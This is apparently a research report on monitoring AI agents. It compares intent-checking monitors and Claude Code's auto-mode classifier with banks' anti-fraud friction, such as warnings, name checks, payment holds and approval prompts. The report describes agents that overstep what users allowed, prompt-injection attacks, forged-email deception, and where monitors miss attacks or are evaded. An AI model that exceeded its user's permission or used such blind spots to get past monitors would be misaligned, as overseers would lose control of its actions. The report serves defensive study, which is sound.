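About half the cases in the tests above are harmful, but the share in real work is almost certainly lower. The next table assumes that one case in 1,000 is harmful and applies the false-alarm formula from the bank example.

| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per harmful case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage monitor of Hossain and colleagues | 89.2% | 4.2% | 47 |
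| Language model, actions chosen by improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 81 |
| Language model, all actions | 81.5% | 11.8% | 144 |
| AScope on AgentDojo | 98.6% | 22.7% | 230 |

The lineage monitor's precision would fall from 95.5% in the test to about 2%. If harmful cases were as rare as scams among UK bank transfers, all the figures in the last column would be about 13 times as high. The tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking. The first row counts single actions, and a run may contain many of them. AScope might also raise fewer false alarms on runs without any attack.

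There is also little evidence on attackers who learn how a monitor works. Hossain and colleagues tested one strategy for evading their monitor, and the number of harmful actions it caught fell from 69 to 60 out of 80. They fixed the strategy before the test, whereas a real attacker could keep revising it. When some events were missing from the log, the monitor caught only 51 of 80, and the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks because the monitor blocked whatever it could not assess.

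Zhang, Yang and Xu also staged attacks on two small systems of cooperating agents. Their method caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. They leave two harder tests to future work, one with attackers who know about the monitor and one with harmless runs that include sensitive operations. The second test matters more for detecting supplier fraud, because a genuine change of bank details is a sensitive operation.

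## Tests of monitors that compare actions with the user's purpose

Intent-level monitors compare an agent's actions with the user's purpose. In tests, they caught most attacks that used planted instructions, and Google and Anthropic now run them in their products. They do little against attacks that use false information, because an agent misled this way does harm while still pursuing the user's purpose.

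### Where the monitor gets the purpose

A monitor can get the purpose from three sources:

- **The current request.** The monitor compares each action with what the user has just asked for.
- **A policy written for the task.** Before the work starts, software turns the request into a list of permitted goals, resources and limits.
- **A standing profile of the agent's job.** The company describes once what the agent is for, and the monitor uses this description in every run.

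Suppose a clerk tells the accounts agent to pay the supplier invoices due this week, and the agent also edits a supplier's account number. A policy for this task might let the agent only read supplier records and make payments, in which case the edit would break the policy. A standing profile of the agent's duties would allow the edit, because those duties include keeping supplier records current. A narrow statement of purpose catches more attacks, but it also blocks more of the unrequested steps that legitimate tasks require.

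The choice of source also determines whether the monitor trusts the user who makes the request or the people who can edit the company's documents.

### Checking each step against the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe an early monitor that relies on the request. It uses a language model and works in three steps:

1. The model extracts every instruction from each new message, including instructions inside tool results. The user's own instructions become the list of goals.
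2. For every other instruction or tool call $e$, the model gives a score $c(e,t)$ from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal $t$.
3. The monitor adds up the scores:

$$C(e) = \sum_t c(e,t)$$

When a user wants to book a meeting room, the monitor gives a search for free rooms a high score as an intermediate step. If the total score is 0, the monitor blocks the tool call or warns the agent about the instruction, and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

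On AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, the strongest attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against an agent running GPT-4o. With Task Shield this fell to 2.1%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%. Task Shield protected the banking agent least, with 6.3% of attacks still succeeding, compared with at most 1.4% for the other three, possibly because a planted order to send money looks much like a banking agent's ordinary work. Task Shield allows any instruction that contributes even slightly to the user's goals.

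Task Shield also accepts tool results that merely supply information for the user's task. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user wants a dentist's appointment, so the agent looks up the dentist's contact details. If those details were false, the agent would contact the wrong person even though every step would still serve the request.

AlignmentCheck, which Meta released in April 2025, judges an agent's whole run instead of scoring single instructions. It compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective and flags contradictions or changes of goal (Meta, *AlignmentCheck*). Meta already used the set of defenses that includes AlignmentCheck in production, but Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called this tool "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in Meta's own dataset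 and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. The complete set of defenses cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but that set also includes a separate filter for malicious text.

### Repeating the run with the request hidden

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, avoid having a language model judge whether an action fits the request. Their method tests whether the action depends on the request at all. Write $a$ for the agent's next action, $u$ for the user's request, $h$ for the agent's earlier actions and $o$ for the tool results so far. If a planted instruction has taken over the agent, then

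$$P(a \mid u,h,o) \approx P(a \mid o)$$

so the agent would probably do the same thing if it had never seen the request. MELON checks this as follows:

1. It collects the tool results so far and gives them to a second copy of the model. In place of the user's request, the copy gets a neutral task, which is to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it.
2. It stores the tool calls that the copy proposes.
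3. Before the real agent's next tool call goes through, MELON compares it with all the stored calls. If one is similar enough, MELON stops the run.

The method needs to store the copy's earlier calls because the copy, which has no other task, starts the attacker's task immediately, while the real agent may finish the user's task first.

MELON is a cross-run monitor. It changes the request, which the operator controls, and reuses the tool results from the real run, so it can avoid much of the difficulty of rerunning an agent that handles real money.

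With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.24%. However, it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Repeating the user's request to the agent during the run raised this share to 76.3%, and attacks then succeeded 0.32% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed across three models. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to write something, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON missed these because it compares only tool calls. The attack on Bunq's assistant was of the same kind, since it could have made the assistant show customers a phishing message.

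### A policy for one task

Cai and colleagues' AScope, the monitor from the previous section that combines agents' messages with the operating system's records, also derives a policy for each session from the user's first request and the agent's declared plan. The policy lists the permitted goals, the resources the agent may use and any explicit constraints. A user can replace it with a template.

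A planted instruction can't change the policy if the software writes it before the agent reads any outside material. But if the agent makes its plan after opening the forged email, the policy may include the criminal's account number as part of the task. The software also has to anticipate what the task will require, which is hard when the agent learns this only as it works. Conseca, a system by Tsai and Bagdasarian that Copty and colleagues cite as related work, writes its policies in a form that a person can check.

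### A standing profile of the agent's job

In November 2026, Copty and colleagues published tests of the Microsoft method described earlier, which derives an agent's purpose from the organization's own documents. A language model writes this purpose down as an Intent Profile with five parts, shown here with invented entries for the accounts agent:

| Part | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
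| Purpose | The agent's mission and what counts as success | Pay what the company owes, on time |
| Function | The tasks and workflows it may carry out | Keep supplier records current and pay invoices |
| Tools | The tools it may use, with conditions and limits | Payments of up to £10,000 to suppliers on record |
| Data | The sources it may use and restrictions on them | Supplier records and company mail, but no payroll files |
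| Boundaries | Prohibited behavior, and when to refuse or refer a case to someone | No payments to employees |

In the first test, a language model sorted 887 simulated interactions with 35 agents into four classes. Benign interactions fit the agent's job. Out-of-scope requests are innocent but fall outside it. Abusive requests are deliberate attempts to use the agent for something else, and malicious interactions contain an explicit attack, such as trying to steal data.

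The test calculates an F1 score for each class, which combines precision with recall (the share of the class that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score for a class is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four classes, so a model cannot get a high score by doing well only on the easy classes.

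| What the model saw besides the interaction | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out of scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| The original policies and configuration | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| The Intent Profile | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

Giving the model the original documents improved the average by only two points, even though the profile was made from them. The profile added another 34 points. The largest gain was for out-of-scope requests, most of which the model had labeled benign when it had only the documents. For example, asking a travel agent's assistant for help with a tax return looks harmless unless the assistant's purpose is stated explicitly.

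The gain may be smaller in real companies. Copty and colleagues used short invented summaries of an organization's policies, while real policies are spread over many documents that may contradict each other. MAI-Thinking-1 both extracted the profiles and decided which generated samples were good enough to keep, which could bias the results in the profiles' favor. A manual review of 100 samples found 98 correctly labeled.

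### Ten thousand runs with planted instructions

The second test is more relevant to deceived agents because it used complete trajectories and determined harm by checking what had changed in the simulated environment. Copty and colleagues ran AgentDojo's four agents with GPT-4o and no defenses, producing 10,536 usable trajectories. The attacker fully achieved the planted objective in 2,480 of them. The monitors had to distinguish these from 7,959 trajectories in which the attack failed and 97 with no attack.

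Each monitor scored every run for how malicious it looked. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen run from the other group (a tie counts as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on the operator's alarm threshold or on how rare harmful runs are, so an operator cannot use it to predict how many alarms will be false.

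Copty and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from the other results. At a threshold of 0.5, the profile-based monitor caught 93.3% of the 2,480 harmful runs, or about 2,314. Since 75.9% of its alarms were correct, it must have raised about 3,050 alarms, of which about 735 were false. Dividing by the 8,056 other runs gives a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. The last column uses the base-rate formula from the bank example and assumes that one run in 1,000 is harmful.

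| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful runs caught | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the agent's job | 0.843 | 70.1% | 11.5% | 65.3% | 0.6% |
| Raw configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 13.0% | 68.4% | 0.7% |
| Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 9.1% | 75.9% | 1.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 95.9% | 7.1% |

The profile-based monitor would raise about 98 false alarms for every harmful run it caught, and AlignmentCheck about 13. The profile-based monitor ranked runs better than AlignmentCheck did, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it. Copty and colleagues report that it did particularly well at low false-alarm rates, so a stricter threshold might raise its precision to AlignmentCheck's level or higher. Operators would have to find that threshold using their own data.

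Real false-alarm rates could also differ because almost all the runs without a successful attack still contained a failed one, whereas most of an ordinary company's runs would contain no attack. The 97 harmless runs are too few to establish the real rate. Even if a monitor had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which would limit precision to about 3% at this base rate.

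It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from telling the monitor the agent's purpose. All four monitors received the user's request and the same record of the run. AlignmentCheck was given no description of the agent's job, yet its AUROC was 6.6 points higher than that of the first monitor in the table. The design of a monitor's instructions can therefore change AUROC by more than the profile's 4-point lead over AlignmentCheck. The profiles also included rules about how far to trust tool results and where the values in a tool call may come from, which could help against planted instructions whatever the agent's job is.

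AlignmentCheck's error rates vary widely between tests. Its false-alarm rate was 1.2% in this test, 2.5% in Meta's and 9.8% in the test by Cai and colleagues, where it caught nearly all successful attacks. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, 7%, 3% and 1% of its alarms, respectively, would be for harmful runs. A company could not safely use any one of these figures to decide how many people it needs to review alarms.

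In a third test, Copty and colleagues used the profile to rewrite or block requests and tool results before the agent saw them. Simulated agents responded correctly to 85% of interactions, averaged over the four classes, compared with 78% for an existing filter called DataFilter and 69% without protection. Both filters scored 66% on malicious interactions. The profile-based filter reduced correct responses to benign requests from 97% to 91%. When the researchers instead added the profile to the agent's standing instructions, agents responded correctly to 83% of interactions, only slightly more than with two existing methods (81% and 80%).

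### Monitors in use at Google and Anthropic

Google announced a purpose-checking monitor for the agent in its Chrome browser in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this User Alignment Critic as a separate model that decides whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't pass instructions to it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same design in August 2026. Neither account gives error rates, although Google tests the agent continuously with simulated attacks.

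The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode approves or blocks the programming agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier originally read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them, and removed the agent's text so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. AlignmentCheck, by contrast, reads the agent's reasoning, which may reveal a change of goal but may also contain a persuasive excuse.

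The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Missed, of 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Missed, of 1,000 simulated data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
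| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 83% of them, it would raise about five false alarms for each harmful action it caught, a precision of 17%. That is much better than the monitors in the AgentDojo test, but this figure is per action rather than per run, and a run can contain hundreds of actions, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because it comes from only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. Those cases came from an overeager agent that nobody had deceived. The simulated data thefts are closer to what a deceived agent might do.

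A false alarm from these monitors does less harm than one in a bank, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task without involving anyone. Low precision is therefore easier to accept.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now receives facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the people who reviewed the same commands. Anthropic did not publish a new false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier now blocks more legitimate work. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but it isn't known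 how many of those blocks were correct.

The same report says that none of 720 planted-instruction attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This was mostly due to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when Claude ran without the classifier. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show how much an automatic reviewer can add. In the same evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's reviewer on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

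Attackers who design an attack around a particular monitor can do much better than these tests suggest. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a researcher who made a handful of attempts to get past auto mode and succeeded in most of them. By November, auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

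### The supplier email with an order and with a lie

To see what these methods can and can't catch, suppose again that the clerk has asked the accounts agent to pay the supplier invoices due this week. The forged email contains either a hidden order to change the supplier's account number or only a false statement that the supplier has changed banks.

| Monitor | Hidden order | False statement |
|---|---|---|
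| Task Shield | Probably blocks the edit, unless it judges that a new account number helps to pay the invoice | Passes, because the statement is information for the task |
| MELON | Blocks the edit, because the copy without the request proposes it too | Passes, because the copy finds no order and only summarizes the email |
| Intent Profile | Can raise an alarm, because the agent obeyed an outsider | Passes, because updating records and paying invoices are the agent's job |
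| A monitor that cannot read the email | Depends on whether the request covers the edit | Same verdict as for the hidden order |

None of the tests included this case, so these are predictions based on how the methods work. The predictions assume that the hidden order takes the agent away from its task, which is less clear when the order resembles the agent's normal duties.

The last row illustrates the limit on monitors that see identical records. A monitor that reads only the request and the tool calls must treat both versions alike if the agent makes the same calls in each. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in auto mode, where the classifier cannot determine whether an agent acting on a job number that the user never mentioned looked the number up or made it up.

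A strict monitor could still prevent the fraud. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. Under such a rule, the accounts agent could not introduce an account number that the clerk hadn't named. Like the strict rules discussed earlier, this would also block legitimate changes of bank details.

Honest suppliers often write "please update your records", which is an instruction. MELON's copy of the agent, which runs without the user's task, might obey it, and MELON would then block the real agent's edit. A criminal who only announced the new account number, without giving an instruction, would get through.

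Banks run into the same limit when they ask customers about their intentions. A customer who believes in a fake investment fund will truthfully confirm the payment, just as the accounts agent's principal would confirm that the company wants to pay its supplier. It would be more useful to check whether the account belongs to the supplier, which cannot be determined from the purpose of the payment.

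### Requests that leave the purpose open

A monitor also has little to compare actions with when the user's request is vague. "Deal with my email" could cover almost anything an email asks for. All nine of MELON's false alarms in 97 harmless tasks came from requests of this kind, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. MELON raised the alarm because the agent, which was supposed to follow the page's instructions, acted the same way as the copy that had never seen the request. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real danger, because the user has let an unverified page decide what the agent does. That is fair, but a user who wants the list done will still regard the alarm as a failure. Task Shield instead lets a to-do list fill in the details of the user's request, which would make it hard to reject an order that someone had slipped into the list.

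Vague requests also make it hard to judge consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

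*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately ambiguous about which things the agent could change or how much risk it could take. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81% of those that exceeded what the user had allowed, partly because it allows file edits inside the user's project without sending them to the classifier. Anthropic has made improvements since the test, and such requests are probably rarer in ordinary use. But the result shows how much the published error rates depend on users saying clearly what they want.

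When a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask the user what they mean. If a user says "cancel my job" while several jobs are running, asking which one gives both the agent and the monitor a clear purpose to work from. Auto mode already does some of this. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and hands the decision to a person. If nobody is present, the program ends.

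Asking the user works less well for agents that people use to avoid being interrupted. An agent also has to notice that a request is ambiguous before it can ask about it, and a deceived agent often sees no ambiguity. Even if the accounts agent did ask about the new account number, the clerk might not know whether it was genuine.

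## Warnings, name checks, delays and approval prompts

Friction is anything that slows or interrupts an action so that someone can reconsider or check it. Banks use it when they suspect a scam but cannot prove it, and a company could use it for agent actions that a monitor flags. In the main randomized trial, written warnings had little effect on their own, but adding a prominent way to cancel or postpone prevented most scam payments and also some honest ones. Pausing a deceived agent or repeating a question to it helps little unless someone uses the interruption to get evidence the agent did not have.

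### A randomized trial of payment warnings

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) recruited 15,888 UK adults to use a simulated banking app, and 8,958 of them finished. Each participant received three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three, chosen at random, was a scam with signs that a careful reader could spot. Participants earned rewards for paying the honest requests and avoiding the scam.

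The control group saw warnings like those in real banking apps. Other groups saw one or more of these changes:

- messages about the money they could lose and about what other people do
- prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank
- a risk assessment, so that warnings appeared mainly on suspicious payments

| Version of the app | Participants who paid the scam | Honest payments completed |
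|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings and buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Ordinary warnings, messages and buttons | 8% | about 37% |
| Warnings mainly on suspicious payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on suspicious payments, and buttons | 4% | 50% |

The messages alone reduced the share of people who paid the scam by about a fifth. They had no effect on payment of the fake tax bill, perhaps because people feared the tax office more than losing the money. The effect also disappeared when the scam was the third request rather than the first, which suggests that participants' attention had lapsed. The buttons worked at least as well on the third request as on the first. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who are already suspicious need an easy way out more than information.

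Abandoned honest payments are a bigger problem in real life than in the trial, because real scams are much rarer. In the trial, one request in three was a scam, and buttons on every payment prevented 55% of the scam payments that people would otherwise have made and 25% of the honest ones. About one in 13,000 UK Faster Payments is a scam, so at the same rates people would abandon about 6,000 honest payments for every scam prevented. If the app showed the buttons only after an alert, and five out of six alerts were false, people would abandon about two honest payments for every scam prevented.

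The trial probably overstates this drawback. The researchers told participants that some requests might not be legitimate, which made them warier than usual, and a customer who postpones an honest payment can still make it the next day. But the trial may also overstate the benefit, because no criminal was on the phone urging participants to continue. A test with real customers would need many millions of payments because scams are so rare. The randomized trial planned in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (2023), on a major Chinese payment platform, might be large enough.

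### Payment alerts at National Australia Bank

National Australia Bank (NAB) shows customers an alert when a payment seems out of character or otherwise suggests a scam. NAB (2025) reports that customers received almost one million alerts in the six months to March 2025 and then abandoned payments worth more than A$195 million. Over the same period, the bank itself stopped or recovered A$48 million.

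The A$195 million is the value of payments that NAB counts as abandoned because the customer decided not to proceed after making enquiries or reviewing the details, whether or not a scam was involved. Some of these customers had made a mistake. iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* explains that the alerts are also meant to help people catch errors when they set up a new payment. Others may have been frightened out of an honest purchase, or may have paid later or from another bank. Some would have changed their minds without an alert, and NAB gives no figures for a comparison group that did not receive one.

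An earlier NAB announcement suggests how large these other groups could be. The bank reported that customers abandoned a daily average of 12% of payments after an alert over 15 weeks in 2023. In the trial by Akesson and colleagues, buttons deterred about 25% of honest payments. All the payments abandoned at NAB could therefore in principle have been honest, although some were almost certainly scams that customers escaped.

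The value of abandoned payments also fell from about A$18 million a week in 2023 to A$7.5 million a week in 2024–25. This could be because the alerts were better targeted, there were fewer scam attempts, or customers had learned to ignore the alerts. To find out, NAB would have to follow up a sample of the abandoned payments or withhold alerts from some customers at random, which would be hard to justify to those who then lost money.

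### Why victims pay after a warning

*Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), Axiom Economics' report for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), gives several reasons why warnings fail. Criminals create urgency or fear, so victims decide quickly and without reflection. People who see warnings on routine payments get used to clicking past them. By the time victims reach the payment screen, many have already committed themselves and want to get the unpleasant part over with. Someone who has made a small first payment may also look for signs that it was a good decision, and the criminal can supply them, for example with a fake statement showing profits.

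Axiom Economics suggests showing fewer warnings, aiming them at risky payments and giving people time to deliberate. It also suggests warning people earlier, on the marketplace or messaging app where the scam begins. The advice is sensible, but the case for targeting rests partly on the trial by Akesson and colleagues, so the report is not independent confirmation of that trial. Axiom Economics acknowledges there is less research on whether such measures work outside experiments.

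*Scam alert* (Martin, 2026) reports research by Australia's Commonwealth Bank in which 30% of scam victims had suspected fraud but paid anyway. In a survey reported by Finextra, only a third of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

Warnings that reach people before a scam begins have also had mixed results. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014) with 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them with a warning about one of two types of fraud, or with questions about television as a control. Two or four weeks later, the researchers tried a mock fraud on them. Both warnings made people less susceptible. The warning about the same type of fraud as the mock one led more people to refuse outright, but its effect seemed to fade over time. A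 warning about the specific type of scam may therefore work best just before the payment.

The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* attributes a 75% reduction in risky transfers to warning letters that Australia's competition and consumer regulator sent to potential fraud victims. Most warnings have a much smaller effect. The summary does not describe a comparison group, so some of the reduction may have come from people who would have stopped anyway.

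Teaching people the signs of a scam can make them distrust honest messages. Klement's *From scam to spam* describes an experiment in which training helped people identify scams but also led them to dismiss many more genuine bank messages, which contained some of the same signs. The training seems to have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the two apart. An agent whose developer tells it to beware of changed bank details could react the same way.

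### Checking the name on the account

UK banks used to process transfers using only the account number and ignore the recipient's name, although customers expected them to check it as they would on a cheque (Bentham's Gaze, *Confirmation of Payee is coming*, 2019). Confirmation of Payee now compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and reports whether they match before the customer pays. The PSR first required this of the six largest banks and has since extended the requirement. Frontier Economics puts coverage at around 99% of Faster Payments.

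The name check is meant to prevent malicious redirection, whose share of APP losses more than halved between 2020 and 2025, while the service was spreading. The fall is consistent with the check working, but it does not show how much the check contributed. Losses from malicious payee scams rose during part of that period, which lowers redirection's share even if redirection scams are no less common. Banks also introduced many other controls.

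Unlike a warning, a name check gives the payer new information. In the supplier example, it would compare the supplier's name with the name on the criminal's account, which is not in the forged email or the agent's log. A company could also block its agent from paying whenever the names don't match, whereas a human customer can often choose to pay despite a mismatch.

The criminal can get around the check fairly easily by opening an account in a company name that closely resembles the supplier's, or by adding a second lie, for example that the supplier now collects payments through a finance company. An agent that believes this will enter the finance company's name, which will match the name on the account. The paying company can prevent this by comparing the account name with the one on its original contract, but it will then have to deal by hand with suppliers that really have changed their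 arrangements.

### Calls from bank staff

A conversation lets the bank ask questions that nobody has prepared for. About 12 firms told Frontier Economics that since April 2023 they had intervened more often or spoken more with customers. Some set up specialist teams for complex cases. These teams try to interrupt the scam and help the customer see the payment differently, which staff call "breaking the spell".

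NAB's head of investigations says criminals coach their victims on what to tell bank staff during these calls. A question such as "Is this for building work?" can then do more harm than good, because the customer gives the rehearsed answer and the bank records that it has checked. One firm told Frontier Economics that alerting customers is different from asking them to provide evidence. A request for the builder's contract or the fund's registration number is harder to satisfy with a rehearsed answer, and staff can check what the customer provides without relying on the customer's judgment. Criminals can forge documents, but staff can compare them with outside records.

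Frontier Economics does not give a success rate for such calls. In the survey reported by Finextra, 73% of UK adults doubted that making customers call their bank would be effective, and 75% doubted the value of delaying payments for up to 72 hours. The survey measured opinions, not how much fraud these steps prevent, and people who have never been caught in a scam may underestimate how much they would need the interruption.

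### Holding a payment

Since October 30, 2024, UK law has let banks and other payment firms hold an outgoing payment for longer, up to 72 hours, when they suspect fraud or dishonesty. The government wanted to give them time to investigate complex cases without disrupting legitimate payments. A hold also removes the time pressure that many scams depend on. It should help more against a false emergency, such as a call from someone posing as the police, than against an investment scam, whose victim may have been thinking about the payment for weeks.

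Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments, but firms did not provide comparable data on how many payments they held, for how long, or how many were legitimate. Frontier Economics therefore concludes that friction has increased but cannot say by how much. The data are also insufficient to calculate how many scams the holds prevented.

Firms add friction mainly for riskier payments and customers, including cryptocurrency purchases, international transfers and people they consider vulnerable. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever. Another said it held more payments at first but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments.

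There is little sign of wider harm. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the year from October 2024, and the Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few customer complaints about delays. Some kinds of payment have suffered more. One stakeholder described payments through outside apps that took six to 16 screens, and said their completion rate fell by around 10 percentage points after one firm required a card reader for first payments to a merchant. Firms also worried about business customers, because a delay can hold up wages, supplies or a property purchase.

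### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold pays for itself if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the delay. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is right, $q$ the chance that the hold reveals the truth in time, $L$ the loss if the scam succeeds, and $c$ the average cost of a hold, including staff time and the harm to honest customers. The rule is

$$p \times q \times L > c$$

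If one alert in six is right, the hold reveals the truth in 30% of real scams, and the average loss is £2,300, a hold is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.30 \times £2{,}300 = £115$$

The bank should therefore hold the payment if doing so costs less than £115 on average. The 30% is an assumption, because banks have not published a figure. The result also depends heavily on the other numbers. At the 4.4% precision from the earlier example, the hold would be worth only about £30. The £2,300 is the average loss in a whole case, which often includes several payments. If the bank catches only the last payment, or if the victim pays the criminal again the next day, the hold saves much less. The saving should also exclude money that the bank could have recovered anyway. According to Frontier Economics, receiving firms returned 16% of the value that victims claimed, which would reduce the £115 to about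 £97.

The same rule applies to an agent's payments. Suppose, as before, that a company processes 200 changes of bank details a year and two are forged, so $p$ is 1%. For the table, suppose also that a call to the real supplier would expose 90% of forgeries.

| Hold | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ | Worth per hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scam case at a bank | 1 in 6 | 30% | £2,300 | £115 |
| The same, but only one average payment saved | 1 in 6 | 30% | £749 | £37 |
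| One average purchase scam payment | 1 in 6 | 30% | £449 | £22 |
| Agent's payment to a changed account, with no further check | 1 in 100 | 0% | £8,400 | £0 |
| Agent's payment to a changed account, with a call to the supplier | 1 in 100 | 90% | £8,400 | £76 |

A bank customer may calm down or talk to a relative during a hold, but an agent that waits 72 hours and then reads the same email will probably reach the same conclusion, so the wait alone is worth nothing. With the phone call, the hold is worth £76, even though 99 in 100 alerts are false. A few minutes of an employee's time usually costs less than that.

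### How often people approve an agent's actions

The most common form of friction for agents is the approval prompt, which shows a person the agent's proposed action and waits for a yes or no. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent Claude Code accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the proposed actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

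Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in an approval prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

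The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline during the session may also partly reflect differences between people, since testers who approve everything quickly will see more prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a company should not rely on routine prompts as its main protection. The decline also resembles the one in the payment trial, where the messages lost their effect by the third request.

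Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode without checks. Too many prompts can therefore leave a company with less oversight than a few would.

People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of these rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, because a user may want the work done differently, but they show that people read the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a similar pattern in another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something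 looked unusual.

In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

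### Who answers the prompt

An approval prompt can only be as good as the information that whoever answers it has. In the supplier example, the company could send the prompt to the agent, another model or an employee.

Asking the agent whether it is sure usually leads to the same mistake, because the agent treats the forged email as real and will cite it as the reason for paying. Some deceived agents in *ScamWorld* expressed concern about a payment and then made it anyway. The question might help if the agent had overlooked something in its own records, such as a misspelled sender address, but a careful forgery contains no such error.

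A fresh model is harder to manipulate because it has not been exposed to persuasion throughout the run. Anthropic's classifier has this advantage because it does not read the agent's messages or the tool results, but this also means it cannot check where an account number came from. When Anthropic included the messages and tool results, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Even with the complete record, a fresh model could not determine whether the supplier has really changed banks.

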